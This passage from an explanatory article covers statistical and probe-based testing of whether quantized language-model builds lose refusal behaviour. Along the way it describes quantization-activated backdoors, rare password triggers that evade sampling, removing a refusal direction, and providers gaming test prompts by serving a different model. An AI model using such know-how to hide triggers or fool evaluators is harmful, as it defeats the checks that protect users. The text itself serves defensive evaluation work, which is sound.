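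The 333 prompts on which the builds agree can't show which build complies more, so the test uses only the other 67. If rounding had no net effect, either build would be equally likely to be the one that complies on each of these prompts. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then be about one in 2 million. The net change is 54 − 13 = 41 prompts, or 10.3 percentage points.

Pairing makes the evidence much stronger because it compares the builds on the same prompts, whereas separate sets of prompts may differ in difficulty. If Kaya had tested each build on a separate set of 400 prompts and found the same two rates, chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 300 tries.

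An 8-bit build provides a baseline. In Kaya's models, rounding to 8 bits changed the labels on 3% to 10% of harmful requests, but the overall rate never moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. Many of the replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny disturbance could change their labels in either direction. Without this baseline, someone who saw a 4-bit build change 10% of the labels might wrongly conclude that its safety training had failed.

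An 8-bit build is an imperfect control because its weights have changed too. A thorough test therefore includes both a restart, which measures noise from the software, and an 8-bit build, which shows how the labels respond to a very small change in the weights. The tester should compare each build with the original, because if the 8-bit build had also lost refusals, comparing the 4-bit build only with it would hide the loss.

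Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting how many decisions got worse and how many got better, as well as the difference, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the difference.

### How many prompts a test needs

A copy with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so if a copy passes all 3,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. For no changes in 2,400 decisions, Blagojevich and Sunderland give a bound of 0.15%, slightly higher than 3/n, because they use a two-sided interval.

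Detecting a small fall in refusal takes a similar number. If two models answer separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts that each one needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 99% to 98%, n is about 2,300 per model.

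If both models answer the same prompts, the term in brackets becomes the share of prompts on which they differ. The table compares the two designs for a one-point drop.

| Refusal rate | Prompts per model, unpaired | Share of prompts that differ | Prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 | 1% | 800 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 | 2% | 1,600 |
| 55% to 54% | 39,000 | 10% | 7,800 |

Pairing helps most with borderline prompts, but even then detecting a one-point shift takes thousands of them. By the same formula, Kaya's 400 prompts gave an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points in Llama, so a smaller shift could easily have gone undetected.

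A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two builds behave the same. To support that conclusion, a tester can choose a tolerance in advance and check whether the whole range of plausible shifts lies within it. Kaya set the tolerance at 5 points. When a reply already had a compliant start, Llama's plausible range was −3.0 to +3.0 points, so its 4-bit build passed. Ruling out a one-point loss would take far more prompts.

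These calculations also assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. Three thousand rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less evidence than the formula suggests, and a test in English can't set a limit on failures in other languages.

### Probes of activations

Activations, the values a model computes internally before it produces output, are extremely sensitive to changes in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations for each token into a short list of numbers, a fingerprint to compare with the original model's. This detected 4-bit quantization with just two tokens. Like the other tests for equality, it shows that the weights have changed but not whether the change matters.

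Other probes test for activations related to danger. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) translate each layer's activations at the end of a prompt into the words the model seems ready to use. They count the words about risk, illegality and refusal, then compare the counts for 313 dangerous prompts with those for 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one.

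The probe detected a drastic change. Removing Qwen3-4B's refusal direction lowered its score from 0.97 to 0.59 and raised its rate of harmful replies to dangerous prompts from 5% to 90%.

Quantization had subtler effects. Rounding to 8 bits moved the score by at most 0.011 in all six models tested. Rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.90 to 0.85, but its rate of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. These results don't show whether the lower score is an early sign of weakness that harder prompts would expose or a change that doesn't affect behavior. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing the probe does not certify a model as safe, and that a build that passes should still go through behavioral tests.

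The refusal direction is an even less reliable shortcut. In Kadadekar's tests, it barely changed (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. In Kaya's tests, the projection onto this direction was not much better. Across 14 builds of Llama, those with a higher projection tended to comply less (correlation −0.54), but the build with twice the normal rounding error went against this trend. Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was weaker (−0.44) and could be due to chance. Kadadekar also tried the model's uncertainty about the first token and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, but neither identified the dangerous builds.

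### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals. It measures how much a changed copy differs from the original in four features: how often the model uses its most common opening, how many different openings it uses, how evenly it spreads its replies among them, and how long its refusals are. The screen gives more weight to features that tracked lost refusals more closely. A copy that scores above a cutoff goes on to a full safety test.

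The screen flagged 22 of 45 quantized builds, including all ten in which refusal had fallen by at least 10 points while quality held up or fell only slightly. But Kadadekar used the same 45 builds to choose the weighting and the cutoff. Kadadekar then left out one build at a time, recalculated the weighting from the other 44, and scored the omitted build. The screen still flagged all ten, but its features and cutoff were those chosen using all 45 builds.

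Ten builds is also a small sample. Even if they had been new, detecting all ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the screen before using it with other models or software. The screen also still needs the model's replies to harmful requests, so the only work it can save is judging whether each reply is a refusal.

### Triggers that no sample reaches

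Behavioral tests can miss a failure that occurs only on rare inputs. If one prompt in a million triggers the failure, 3,000 random prompts have about a 0.3% chance of including one that does, and it would take about 3 million to raise that chance to 95%. A deliberate trigger can be far rarer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences, so random testing would almost certainly never find a four-token password. Tests of whether two distributions are equal can miss these failures too, because they compare the original's and the copy's answers only on the prompts that someone chose.

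Accidental damage is unlikely to create a password, since that would take many coordinated changes. It can still cause a rare failure, for example by corrupting an expert that handles an unusual subject. A tester with access to the model can look for such faults by choosing prompts that use every expert, or by comparing each layer's output with the original's.

An attacker can also prepare a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it, as Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in work that Kaya cites. Testing only the full-precision model would miss this, so testers need to examine the build that people will run.

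If the quantization tool always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can also repeat the rounding from a trusted original and compare hashes. Matching hashes would show that nobody altered the quantized copy afterward. This check would not detect the attack that Egashira and colleagues describe, because in that attack the original is already compromised and ordinary rounding activates the harmful behavior.

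### Keeping a reference to compare with

All of these comparisons need a trusted reference. An exact copy of the original weights is best, because testers can run it on new prompts, with any seed, and examine its activations. They should also keep the original software and settings, since a different kernel can change some of the model's decisions even when the weights are identical.

If no exact copy survives, stored answers and log probabilities are the best substitute. They take up far less space than the weights, and a signed hash can protect them from tampering. But they cover only the prompts someone chose to include. A dishonest provider could also recognize those prompts and return the old answers while serving everyone else a different model, a risk Chauvin and colleagues discuss for log-probability tracking. Keeping some prompts secret until they are needed would make this deception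 harder.

Every build in a series of changes should be compared with the same reference. If each build were instead compared with the one before it and allowed to refuse up to one percentage point less often, ten builds in a row could pass, and the last could refuse ten points less often than the original. Comparing every build with the original prevents this drift, but it also preserves any faults the original had.
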